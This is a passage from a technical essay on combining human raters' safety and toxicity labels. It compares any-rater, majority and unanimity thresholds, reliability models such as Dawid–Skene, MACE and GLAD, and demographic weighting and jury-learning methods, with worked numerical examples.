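The cutoff applies to the probability of harm, which is not the same as the vote share. When there is a fact to discover, such as whether a chemical recipe would work, Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. Suppose that 5% of outputs are harmful, and that each rater independently flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones. If exactly one of three raters flags an output, the probability of harm is

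$$q = \frac{0.05 \times 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.05 \times 3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.95 \times 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2} \approx 2.0\%$$

although the vote share is 33%. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Flags from three raters | Probability of harm | Flagging is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | about 1,700 false alarms |
| 1 | 2.0% | 48 false alarms |
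| 2 | 42.8% | 1.3 false alarms |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.04 false alarms |

For these raters, a majority is the best rule if a miss is between 1.3 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range the any-rater rule is better, and below it unanimity is. Unanimity is therefore best when the two errors are equally bad, because harmful outputs are so rare that an output with exactly two flags is more likely to be harmless than harmful. In an adversarial test set where half of the outputs are harmful, an output with a single flag would have a 28% chance of being harmful, and the any-rater rule would be best if a miss were more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The same panel may therefore need different thresholds for ordinary traffic and adversarial tests. Correlated mistakes would also change these numbers, since a second flag would add less evidence.

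A threshold that suits decisions about individual items can also give a misleading harm rate. With the raters above, the expected rate is 30.7% under the any-rater rule, 7.1% under a majority and 2.7% under unanimity, while the true rate is 5%. The any-rater rule may still be right for deciding which outputs to block, but the rate it gives reflects how cautious the rule is more than how the model behaves.

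When votes express values, as with the degrading joke in the previous section, there is no hidden fact for q to describe, so the formula needs a further argument. One possible argument is that if each person who objects loses an amount a when the joke appears, and everyone else loses b when it is blocked, blocking it does less total harm when the share of objectors exceeds b/(a + b). This cutoff resembles the formula's, but the argument holds only if losses are comparable between people, the raters represent those affected, and a large enough gain for some people can justify any loss to others. Someone who thinks that a targeted minority deserves special protection, or that free expression should not depend on such sums, would reject it. Choosing the threshold is then a political or ethical decision, and statistics can only describe its effects.

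### What each rule is good for

The any-rater rule suits severe, rare harms that are easy to overlook. If only 40% of raters would recognise that a cleaning tip produces a toxic gas, at least one of three raters will notice 78% of the time, a majority 35% and all three 6%. A missed case may injure someone, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of an expert's time. Leite and colleagues recommend the rule for systems that refer comments to human moderators, but call it risky for systems that act against posts automatically. They also use it to label their own training data, because they think a post deserves some flag if it makes anyone uncomfortable.

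The any-rater rule fails when one rater makes a mistake or judges an item very differently from the others. If each rater independently flags 2% of plainly safe items by mistake, the rule marks 5.9% of those items as unsafe with three raters and 18.3% with ten. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had five people rate each of 107,620 online comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Using the highest rating is equivalent to the any-rater rule, and using the median is equivalent to a majority vote. Their figures imply that about 85% of comments were at least slightly toxic by the highest rating, but only 47% by the median. They chose the median because a single outlier often inflated the highest rating. Their sample deliberately over-represented comments that people disagree about,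 so the gap would be smaller for ordinary comments.

A majority threshold is usually the better default for ordinary reporting. One careless or unusually strict rater cannot decide the label, and when votes are correlated, the flagging rate depends less on panel size than under the other two rules. However, a majority threshold hides concerns that only a minority of raters share. Oesterling and colleagues compared rules fitted to each demographic group's labels with rules fitted to the majority's labels. For most groups, they found conversations that the group considered unsafe and the majority did not.

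Majority labels also change easily when the vote is close. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were least consistent, and the majority's harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret the inconsistent answers as a sign that some raters had no real opinion. Some of the flips may come from having fewer raters, since removing raters at random would also change close votes.

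Unanimity makes most sense when a flag leads directly to a penalty, such as deleting a post or suspending an account. Leite and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on unanimous labels will flag a comment only when the offence is evident. Raters may also call a comment toxic without wanting it removed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A removal rule should ideally use votes on removal, but if only harm labels are available, a high threshold partly compensates.

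Unanimity typically fails because one lenient or distracted rater can veto a correct label. If each rater recognises a plainly harmful item 95% of the time, three raters all do so 86% of the time, five 77% and ten only 60%. The same can happen when a single automated judge labels the data repeatedly. In *CompOrca* (2026), one judge labelled the same responses five times for compliance with instructions, not for harm. Each pass flagged between 2.68% and 3.18% of the responses, but only 1.28% were flagged every time. Requiring four flags out of five, or eight out of ten, keeps most of the protection against false positives without giving each rater a veto.

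### Ties and "unsure" votes

An even-sized panel can tie, and choosing how to break ties amounts to choosing k, the number of flags required. With two raters, resolving ties as "unsafe" is the any-rater rule and resolving them as "safe" is unanimity. With four raters and a flag probability of 0.3, an item counts as unsafe 34.8% of the time if two flags are enough, but 8.4% of the time if three are required. Breaking ties at random gives 21.6%, the same expected rate as a majority vote of three raters. An odd panel avoids ties only if every rater gives a definite answer.

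*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a project that trained a classifier to catch any passage of fiction in which someone is injured. Raters answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and ties went to the most injurious label, in the order "Yes", "Unsure", "No". This rule fits the project's aim of almost never missing an injury, but it had little effect on the training labels because 89% of the training passages had only one rater.

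"Unsure" votes can count as no flag, as a flag, or not at all. The choice decides the majority label of the DICES conversation about immigrant housekeepers, which 49% of raters called unsafe and 43% safe. Counting "unsure" as no flag leaves the conversation just short of a majority, while counting it as a flag raises the flagged share to 57%, and excluding those votes raises it to 53%. For Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' responses, counting "uncertain" as a flag would raise the majority rate by 3.3 to 4.5 points and could raise the any-rater rate by up to 10.

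How best to treat an "uncertain" label depends on what the rater meant by it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues offered the label partly for responses to questions that the rater did not consider harmful, such as why guns should be banned entirely. An "uncertain" given for that reason is closer to an objection to the test question than to a suspicion that the response is dangerous, so counting it as a flag would be a mistake. When a rater is uncertain because they can't tell whether a dosage is lethal, it is safer to flag the response or ask an expert.

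Ignoring neutral votes can mean that a comment with fewer toxic votes is flagged while one with more is not. *Wikipedia Detox* is a collection of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each rated by about ten people as toxic, healthy or neither. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) counts a comment as toxic if it has at least three toxic votes and more toxic than healthy votes. A comment with three toxic, two healthy and five neutral votes is therefore toxic, but one with four toxic, five healthy and one neutral vote is not.

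A separate "ambiguous" category avoids forcing an answer. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) applies a supermajority rule to 10,668 image-label pairs and marks a pair ambiguous if raters disagree too much or are too often unsure. Only 61.5% of the pairs received a clear "yes" or "no". A safety evaluator who used such a category would need to report its size beside the harm rate, since leaving out ambiguous items is another way of dropping disputed ones.

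### Combining several harm questions

Raters often answer several questions about an item, such as whether it is biased, misleading or dangerous. In DICES, one "Yes" to any of 16 safety questions makes a rater's overall judgement "unsafe". If there is no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", the judgement is "unsure". Under this rule, just over 60% of judgements were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The rule works like an any-rater threshold applied to questions, so a longer questionnaire tends to produce more unsafe judgements. If a rater mistakenly answered "Yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, their overall judgement would be "unsafe" for about 15% of safe conversations.

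The result also depends on whether one combines the questions or the raters first.

| | Dangerous advice | Bias | Misinformation | Any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three raters consider this item unsafe, but they flag different harms. A majority vote on the raters' overall verdicts therefore labels it unsafe, while a majority vote on each harm labels it safe because no harm gets two votes. The reverse can happen when a policy violation requires two conditions, for example that advice is both dangerous and specific enough to follow. One rater might see both conditions, a second only the danger and a third only the specificity. Each condition then has a majority, although only one rater thinks the advice breaks the policy. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) places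 such cases in the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how votes on logically connected questions can produce an inconsistent verdict.

Raters disagree about categories often enough for this to matter. All three raters marked 1,490 of the Brazilian tweets as toxic, but they all agreed on a category, such as insult or racism, for at most 1,253. Requiring unanimity on each category separately would therefore remove the toxic label from at least 237 tweets. In Kumar and colleagues' data, all five raters chose identical sets of categories for only 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic. Combining each rater's answers first is better for measuring how many outputs people object to. Voting on each question is better when a decision has to cite a particular rule, because it requires enough raters to agree on which rule the output broke.

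When raters vote on each category separately, some projects add a fallback rule in case no category gets enough votes. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI systems, keeps every harm that at least half of the raters selected for a scenario. If no harm reaches half, it keeps the most frequently selected one, so a harm that only a small minority selected can become the scenario's label.

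A label for a whole conversation also has to be split into separate labels for the user and the model. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, at least three people rated each conversation and a majority vote decided whether it was safe. If the vote was "safe", the model's response received the same label. If it was "unsafe", a jury of language models checked the response separately, because the model might have refused a harmful request. Because the jury checked only responses from conversations voted unsafe, its corrections could only lower the number of responses labeled unsafe.

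## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A flag from a rater who rarely raises false alarms is better evidence than a flag from one who often does. The previous section's table of harm probabilities ignored this difference by assuming that all raters are equally reliable. Measuring reliability normally requires correct labels, which the votes are meant to provide. Reliability models try to estimate both the correct labels and each rater's reliability from the votes alone.

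### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They studied patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer.

In their model, each item has one true label that nobody sees, and a proportion π_k of items have the true label k. Each rater r has an *error table* (or confusion matrix), whose entry e_kl is the probability that the rater gives label l to an item whose true label is k. With only two labels, the table reduces to two numbers, the share of unsafe items the rater flags and the share of safe items the rater clears. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model also assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that, given the true label, raters make their errors independently.

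Anyone who knew the error tables could use Bayes' theorem to get the probability q_i(k) that item i has true label k. Let x_ir be the label that rater r gave it. Then

$$q_i(k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_r e^{(r)}_{k,\,x_{ir}}}{\sum_{k'} \pi_{k'} \prod_r e^{(r)}_{k',\,x_{ir}}}$$

where the products run over the item's panel. Anyone who knew the true labels could instead fill in the error tables by counting. Since only probabilities are available, each item counts fractionally towards each label:

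$$e^{(r)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i q_i(k)\,\mathbb{1}[x_{ir}=l]}{\sum_i q_i(k)}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(k)$$

The sums for e run over the items that rater r labelled, and the indicator is 1 when the rater gave label l and 0 otherwise. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, such as the vote shares, and alternates between the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

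Suppose 20% of items are unsafe. Rater A catches 90% of unsafe items and clears 95% of safe ones, while B and C each catch 50% and clear 90%. A flags an item, but B and C do not.

| | If the item is unsafe | If the item is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A flags | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| B does not flag | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C does not flag | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.0324 |

The probability that the item is unsafe is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0324), or 58%, although the majority called it safe. A's flag multiplies the odds that the item is unsafe by 0.9/0.05 = 18, while a pass from B or C multiplies them by only 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Flags and passes from the same rater can carry different weights. B misses a lot but seldom raises a false alarm, so a flag from B would multiply the odds by 5, a much larger shift than B's pass produces. The result also depends on the prior. If only 5% of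 items were unsafe, the same votes would give a probability of 23%.

When the algorithm next updates the error tables, this item adds 0.58 to the count of unsafe items that A flagged and 0.42 to the count of safe items that A flagged. The average of the probabilities over all items also estimates the harm rate. Unlike the thresholds in the previous section, this estimate would come close to the true rate with enough votes if the model's assumptions held.

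Votes from only two raters are not enough to fit the model. With two labels, two raters can produce four vote patterns, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the prior and two per rater). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two language models as the only raters and started the estimates from 400 human gold labels. Even with more raters, the votes can't show which hidden label means "unsafe", because swapping the two labels and adjusting the tables to match fits the votes equally well. Starting the estimates from vote shares usually settles this by assuming that most raters are better than chance.

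### Does weighting improve accuracy?

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) tested several reliability models on language tasks with gold labels. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid–Skene matched 92% of the gold labels and majority voting matched 90%. On data from an online game in which a few skilled players worked alongside many weak ones, the figures were 94% and 88%. On two smaller datasets, weighting made almost no difference. These tasks have more definite answers than many safety questions, so the results are evidence that weighting reduces errors but don't show whether it handles differing values.

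Error tables are especially good at neutralising raters who ignore the items. Paun and colleagues describe a self-confessed spammer in the game who gave nearly everything the most common label. In safety testing, if 5% of items were unsafe, a rater who called everything safe would be right 95% of the time, so a weight based on accuracy or on agreement with others would be high. In a Dawid–Skene model, this rater's "safe" label is equally likely for safe and unsafe items, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

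### Careless raters, difficult items and soft labels

MACE, which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, introduced, replaces the full error table with a simpler account of carelessness. On each item, a rater either tries, with probability θ, or "spams". A rater who tries always gives the true label, while a spammer picks label l with a fixed probability ξ_l that has nothing to do with the item. The probability of label l when the true label is k is therefore

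$$P(l \mid k) = \theta\,\mathbb{1}[l=k] + (1-\theta)\,\xi_l$$

Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume raters who try always give the correct label, but the assumption keeps the model small enough to fit reliably. In the model's best version, the estimated reliability θ correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' accuracy against gold labels on three language tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average agreement with others. The assumption is riskier for safety labels, because the model can treat a rater who reads carefully and reaches a different view only as a spammer.

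GLAD, from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds item difficulty. A rater with ability α labels an item correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

where β is positive and larger for easier items. On a very hard item, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Strong raters were right on 95% of hard images and weak ones on 54%, and everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The description gives 25 good raters for every bad one, but a majority vote would then have made almost no mistakes, so the ratio was probably the other way round. Dawid–Skene does worse than GLAD here because it credits weak raters with their success on easy images and then trusts them too much on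 hard ones.

GLAD also outperformed majority voting with human raters. When 20 people sorted 160 photographs of smiles into genuine and social, GLAD matched expert labels 78% of the time, compared with 72% for majority voting.

Soft Dawid–Skene addresses the original model's extreme probabilities. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, give the example of ten raters who are each 90% accurate on both labels and who split six to four. With equal priors, Dawid–Skene gives the more popular label a probability of

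$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4}{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4 + 0.9^4 \times 0.1^6} \approx 0.988$$

That figure is correct if there is one true label and the ten raters err independently, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of the share of people who would choose the label, which is nearer 60%. Soft Dawid–Skene instead assumes that each item has a true soft label, which is a probability distribution over the possible labels. Each rater draws a label from this distribution and then reports it, making errors at the rates in their own table.

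Ueda and colleagues compared the methods on simulated votes from 1,000 raters who all labelled the same 100 items. They measured the average distance between the estimated and true share for a label.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Soft Dawid–Skene | 0.016 |
| Vote shares | 0.021 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.414 |

Most of the true shares were near one half, and rounding them all to 0 or 1 would have given an error of about 0.41. The original model therefore did little more than turn soft labels into hard ones. Soft Dawid–Skene's small advantage over plain vote shares is weaker evidence, because Ueda and colleagues generated the votes from that model.

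### Combining labels before training or keeping them separate

Developers training a classifier can treat each vote as a separate training example instead of choosing one label per item. An item with two "safe" votes and one "unsafe" vote then appears three times. Combining the votes into one label removes some errors but leaves fewer examples. A majority vote of three independent raters roughly halves a 20% error rate, as shown earlier, but lowers a 40% error rate only to 35.2%.

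Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, formalise this trade-off by comparing upper bounds on a classifier's error. For ordinary training with two labels, keeping K votes separate gives the lower bound when

$$\frac{a_K}{1-\eta_K^{-1/2}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here a_K is how much combining reduces the labels' error rate, η_K measures how much extra information the separate votes add, N is the number of items and δ is the allowed chance that a bound fails. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are better when raters make many mistakes or when each item has few votes. The right-hand side also shrinks as N grows, so the formula favours combining for large datasets. However, upper bounds describe the worst case, so the method with the lower bound may not necessarily train the better classifier.

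Wei and colleagues' experiments support only part of their conclusion. On photographs with three human labels each, of which about 18% were wrong, ordinary training gave 89.8% accuracy with separate labels and 89.5% with majority labels. Their own significance test showed no evidence of a difference (p = 0.708), yet they count this dataset as a win for separate labels. On another set of photographs with fewer wrong labels, majority voting was better, and the difference was clearly significant with at least 15 labels per image. Combining labels also tended to do better on two datasets with only two categories, as in most safety labelling.

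Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show theoretically in *How many labelers do you have?* that a classifier trained on all the votes learns faster and can give better-calibrated probabilities, provided its model of how raters produce labels is accurate. A classifier trained on combined labels learns more slowly but is more robust when that model is wrong.

A third choice is to train on the probabilities from a reliability model. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, found that Dawid–Skene and MACE probabilities produced better toxicity classifiers than vote shares did, but worse classifiers on two tasks with under 1,000 training items each. The toxicity votes came from raters chosen by identity group, while the test labels came from a separate, general crowd, so a method could have scored well by playing down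 the groups' distinctive views.

### When a minority sees harm that others miss

The theory of noisy labels assumes that each item has one correct answer. Under this assumption, a reliability model can count correct flags as mistakes when only a few raters recognise a harm.

Suppose five raters, A to E, label 1,000 outputs. Nobody flags the 800 harmless ones, and everyone flags the 100 that contain open insults. The other 100 contain a coded slur that only D and E recognise, so they flag all 100, while A, B and C wrongly pass them.

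The Dawid–Skene algorithm can end in two different places with these votes, depending on where it starts.

| Starting labels | Final label for coded slurs | Harm rate | Error tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | 10% | D and E wrongly flag 11% of safe items |
| Vote shares | Unsafe | 20% | A, B and C miss half of unsafe items |

The algorithm's estimates never change when it starts from the majority's labels, but when it starts from the vote shares, the probability that a coded slur is unsafe rises from 0.40 to 0.44, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.92, and then approaches 1. The solution reached from the vote shares also has the higher likelihood, so running the algorithm from many random starts and keeping the best fit, as Hovy and colleagues do for MACE, should favour it. Reliability weighting can therefore recover a minority's judgement that a majority vote would discard.

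It stops doing so when the minority is smaller. If only two of ten raters recognise the slur, both starting points lead to the label "safe", and that solution now fits the votes better. The model treats the eight "safe" votes as independent evidence, although they all have the same cause. It therefore attributes errors only to D and E, the only raters who made no mistakes.

The penalty also affects the rater's flags on other items. If a rater catches 90% of open insults and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 18. If flags on coded slurs raise the rater's apparent false-alarm rate to 10%, each flag multiplies the odds by only 9, even on outputs unrelated to slurs.

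GLAD and Dawid–Skene can also reverse a rater's votes. In GLAD, a rater who seems wrong more than half the time gets a negative ability, and the model then treats their "safe" as evidence for "unsafe". Whitehill and colleagues regard this as protection against saboteurs and people who have misunderstood the task. But in the earlier example of an image whose prompt involved a slur against Black people, every Black rater said "safe" and every other rater said "unsafe". If a dataset consisted mostly of such items and had few Black raters, the model could reverse the Black raters' votes. Whitehill and colleagues note that a suitable prior on the ability parameter α makes negative values unlikely. This would prevent the reversal, but those raters' votes would still lose weight.

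### Protecting minority judgements

One remedy is to give each item a separate true label for each group instead of a single one. Ueda and colleagues do this by splitting the votes by group, fitting a model to each part and averaging the results in chosen proportions. D and E are then compared only with people who also recognise the slur, so their agreement raises their estimated reliability. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reviews some other models, which group raters with similar error tables. These don't solve the problem, because all the groups still share one true label, and the models would treat a coherent minority as a group of people who make the same errors.

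Splitting the data requires many votes. In a simulation with 200 raters in one group and 400 in the other, Soft Dawid–Skene with split data was the most accurate method when there were 150 or more items. With 100 items, vote shares adjusted for group size did better. The adjusted shares also did better on a dataset of votes about which people a self-driving car should save, to which Ueda and colleagues had added an artificial difference between men and women. That dataset had 1,853 raters but an average of only ten votes per rater, too few to estimate each rater's error table well.

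GroupAnno keeps the data together and sets each rater's error table to the average of an individual table and a table for the whole group. Ueda and colleagues found that, because GroupAnno's estimates were unstable, it barely improved on Soft Dawid–Skene run without group information, even on votes generated from GroupAnno's own assumptions.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and people within a group disagree. Among Black raters, 71% called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe and 29% did not, so a model fitted to Black raters alone could still penalise whichever raters are in the minority. People who recognise a coded slur may also share a hobby or a website rather than a demographic category.

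Sparse ratings cause problems even without groups. If 5% of items are unsafe and a rater labels 20, they will see about one unsafe item, so the estimate of how often they catch harm will be close to either 0% or 100%. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies this overfitting as a drawback of Dawid–Skene and proposes error tables that draw partly on data from all raters. Paun and colleagues tested a similar approach, which shrinks each rater's table towards the population average when there is little data. It predicted unseen votes better than ordinary Dawid–Skene on two of four datasets, including the smallest, and about equally well on the others. But in the online game it matched only 89% of gold labels, compared with 94% for the ordinary model, probably because skilled and weak players formed two distinct populations. Shrinkage could protect a minority rater from a harsh score based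 on a few items, but it would also make a real difference between groups look smaller.

Correlated errors are harder to fix, and they can also make the model's estimates wrong for ordinary mistakes. If B and C in the worked example always voted alike, C's pass would add no information, and the probability of harm would be 71% instead of 58%. Some extensions model correlations between raters, but in Ueda and colleagues' simulation, one of them had the same error as Dawid–Skene (0.414) because it also assumes a single hard label.

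Analysts can check for a coherent minority before applying any weights. In the ten-rater example, D and E each appear to flag 11% of the 900 "safe" items by mistake. If those mistakes were independent, they would both flag about 11 of the same items. They both flag 100, so they must be responding to something in the outputs. A shared misreading of the guidelines would produce the same pattern, as with the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot. Someone therefore has to read the items or ask the raters for their reasons.

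The most cautious policy is to weight all raters equally and remove people only for signs of carelessness, such as the implausibly fast answers of some DICES raters. Contradictory answers to a repeated question are weaker evidence of carelessness, since hard items also cause them. Equal weighting avoids penalising honest dissent, but it leaves in raters who carefully apply a mistaken reading of the rules. And if only two people on a panel of ten recognise a slur, they are still outvoted.

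## Weighting raters by the groups they represent

Reliability weights depend on how accurate a rater seems to be. Other methods weight raters by the group they represent, either because the panel has too few members of some group or because an item concerns one group more than others. Two raters who recognise a slur could then outweigh eight who don't, if someone has decided that their group's view should count for more.

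### Matching a panel to a population

Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples by *post-stratification*. They sort people into groups and give each person in group s the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s its share of the sample. For safety labels, the weighted vote share is then the sum of P_s × f_s over all groups, where f_s is the fraction of the group's raters who flag the item.

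Suppose eight of the ten raters on a panel are under 40, but half of the chatbot's users are 40 or over.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Flags | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight per rater | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| Weighted flags | 1.25 | 5 | 6.25 |

The plain vote share is 0.4, so a majority vote labels the item safe. The weighted share is 0.625, so a weighted vote labels it unsafe. If one older rater had not flagged the item, the weighted share would be 0.375 and the label would be safe. By a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted estimate from these ten raters is only as precise as an estimate from 6.4 equally weighted raters.

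A rater's weight depends on who else is on the panel, so it is not a trait of the rater, as *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) points out. If three more older raters joined the panel, each older rater's weight would fall from 2.5 to 1.3. Real corrections are often milder than in this example. In the survey for *KorNAT* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models match Korean social values, people over 60 made up 11.47% of respondents but 19.96% of the population. Weighting by age alone would count each of them about 1.74 times.

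The groups used for weighting may also need to combine several characteristics. In an example from *Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, 80% of female graduates support a policy, compared with 20% of everyone else. Women and graduates each make up half of both the sample and the population, but female graduates are three eighths of the sample and only a quarter of the population. Support is therefore 42.5% in the sample and 35% in the population. Weighting by gender and education separately changes nothing, because both totals already match, while weighting by the combination corrects the estimate to 35%. However, each added characteristic divides the sample further, until some groups have too few people to weight. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for such corrections, also notes this limit.

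*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to training data. The researchers simulated votes on 3,000 tweets from a population in which half the people readily call a tweet offensive and half are reluctant to. Some panels had six reluctant raters and three of the other type, so the researchers copied each of the three votes once. Classifiers trained on the copied data predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as classifiers trained on balanced panels did. Without the copies, the predictions got worse as the difference between the two types increased.

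Accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly differed, so a developer who checked only those labels would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying helped only on tweets where raters were almost evenly split. The simulation also favoured the method, because group membership caused all the systematic differences between raters. In practice, weighting removes bias only if the chosen characteristics are related to how people label.

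### Predicting each rater separately

Weights can't help when nobody from a group has rated an item, which is common with three to five raters per item. One solution is to predict how each rater would have labelled the items they never saw.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built such a model on BERT, a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. Each rater has a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The classifier is trained only on that rater's labels, but all the classifiers share one BERT, which is adjusted using every rater's labels. For a new text, the model predicts one label per rater, and any aggregation rule can combine the predictions.

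They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 raters had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The table compares predictions with the majority label. Precision is the share of posts flagged by the classifier that the majority also flagged, recall is the share of posts flagged by the majority that the classifier also flagged, and F1 combines the two.

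| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags per majority flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 | 1.39 |
| Entirely separate model per rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 | 0.72 |
| Shared model, one classifier per rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 | 1.02 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, matters most for estimating a harm rate. Majorities of raters flagged 8.9% of these posts, while the three classifiers would flag roughly 12.3%, 6.4% and 9.0%. The shared model's advantage is modest in F1 but large in estimating the rate.

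The shared model beat ordinary training on only two of six emotion-labelling tasks. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed raters with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Some raters had never given a positive label for a particular emotion, so their classifiers for that emotion had no positive examples to learn from. Crowdworkers who label 20 items each would be even harder to model.

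Sparse labels harm entirely separate models most. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a model trained on soft labels, using four datasets and two language models. The soft-label model had the higher F1, averaged over categories, in all eight comparisons. On the Gab posts, the separate models' combined scores match those of a classifier that never flags anything, which would give a harm rate of zero. The paper did not test the shared version.

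Neither version gives a minority more influence if a majority vote combines the predictions. The benefit is that developers can wait until after training to decide whose votes count.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how individual raters would label an item, then combines the predicted ratings of a "jury" whose composition the user specifies.

The model was trained on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings of online comments. It takes a comment, a rater's identity and the rater's characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation, and predicts the rating from 0 to 4 that this person would give. Like a film recommendation service, it learns about each rater partly from people who rate comments similarly.

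The user decides who fills twelve jury seats, such as six women and six men, and can specify narrower groups such as Black LGBTQ+ women. The system draws 100 juries with that composition, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. In Gordon and colleagues' test, a comment counted as toxic if it scored 1 ("slightly toxic") or more. The system also shows how many juries would have decided differently and finds the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. For example, if one group would rate a comment 0.8 on average and another 1.5, a jury with nine seats for the first group and three for the second gives 0.975. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the score to 1.03, so the comment counts as toxic.

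Users can vary the jury by topic as well, with more women for comments about women, say.

| What the model knows | Average error in predicting a rating |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and individual rater | 0.61 |

Knowing a rater's groups accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from knowing the individual rater. The error fell most for the groups on which the ordinary classifier did worst. For Black raters, it fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the 0.62 for Asian raters.

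Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable juries, non-White people had 2.9 times the representation they had among the dataset's raters. On average, 13.6% of the resulting labels differed from those of an ordinary classifier, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about. Some of those differences may come from the different model rather than the juries. A fairer comparison would run the same system with a jury that matches the dataset's proportions.

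### Newer models

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEM-MoE, a model made of several small networks called experts. For each prediction, it selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics, so that different experts can specialise in how different groups tend to judge text.

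DEM-MoE was more accurate than all its competitors for every demographic group on Kumar and colleagues' comments. Jury learning did much worse, although Gordon and colleagues had developed it on the same data, possibly because only 40% of the raters overlapped between training and test data, which made knowledge of individuals less useful. On the DICES chatbot conversations, however, a fine-tuned Llama model beat DEM-MoE. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak influence of demographics on those ratings. DICES is the only one of their five datasets about chatbot safety, so the result counts against relying on demographic models for chatbot safety labels.

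Xu and colleagues also had language models rate items while playing a person of a given background. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, came closer to human ratings than always guessing the average would have on three of five datasets, including DICES, but did worse than that baseline on politeness and doctor–patient conversations. The researchers warn that such ratings can reproduce stereotypes and should never replace ratings from real people.

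It is safer to combine model labels with a smaller number of human labels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) evaluates such methods for estimating each group's average rating. Suppose a model predicts that a group would flag 30% of outputs, but its predictions are 5 percentage points too low on a random sample that members of the group also rated. The corrected estimate is 35%, and the human sample also gives a margin of error.

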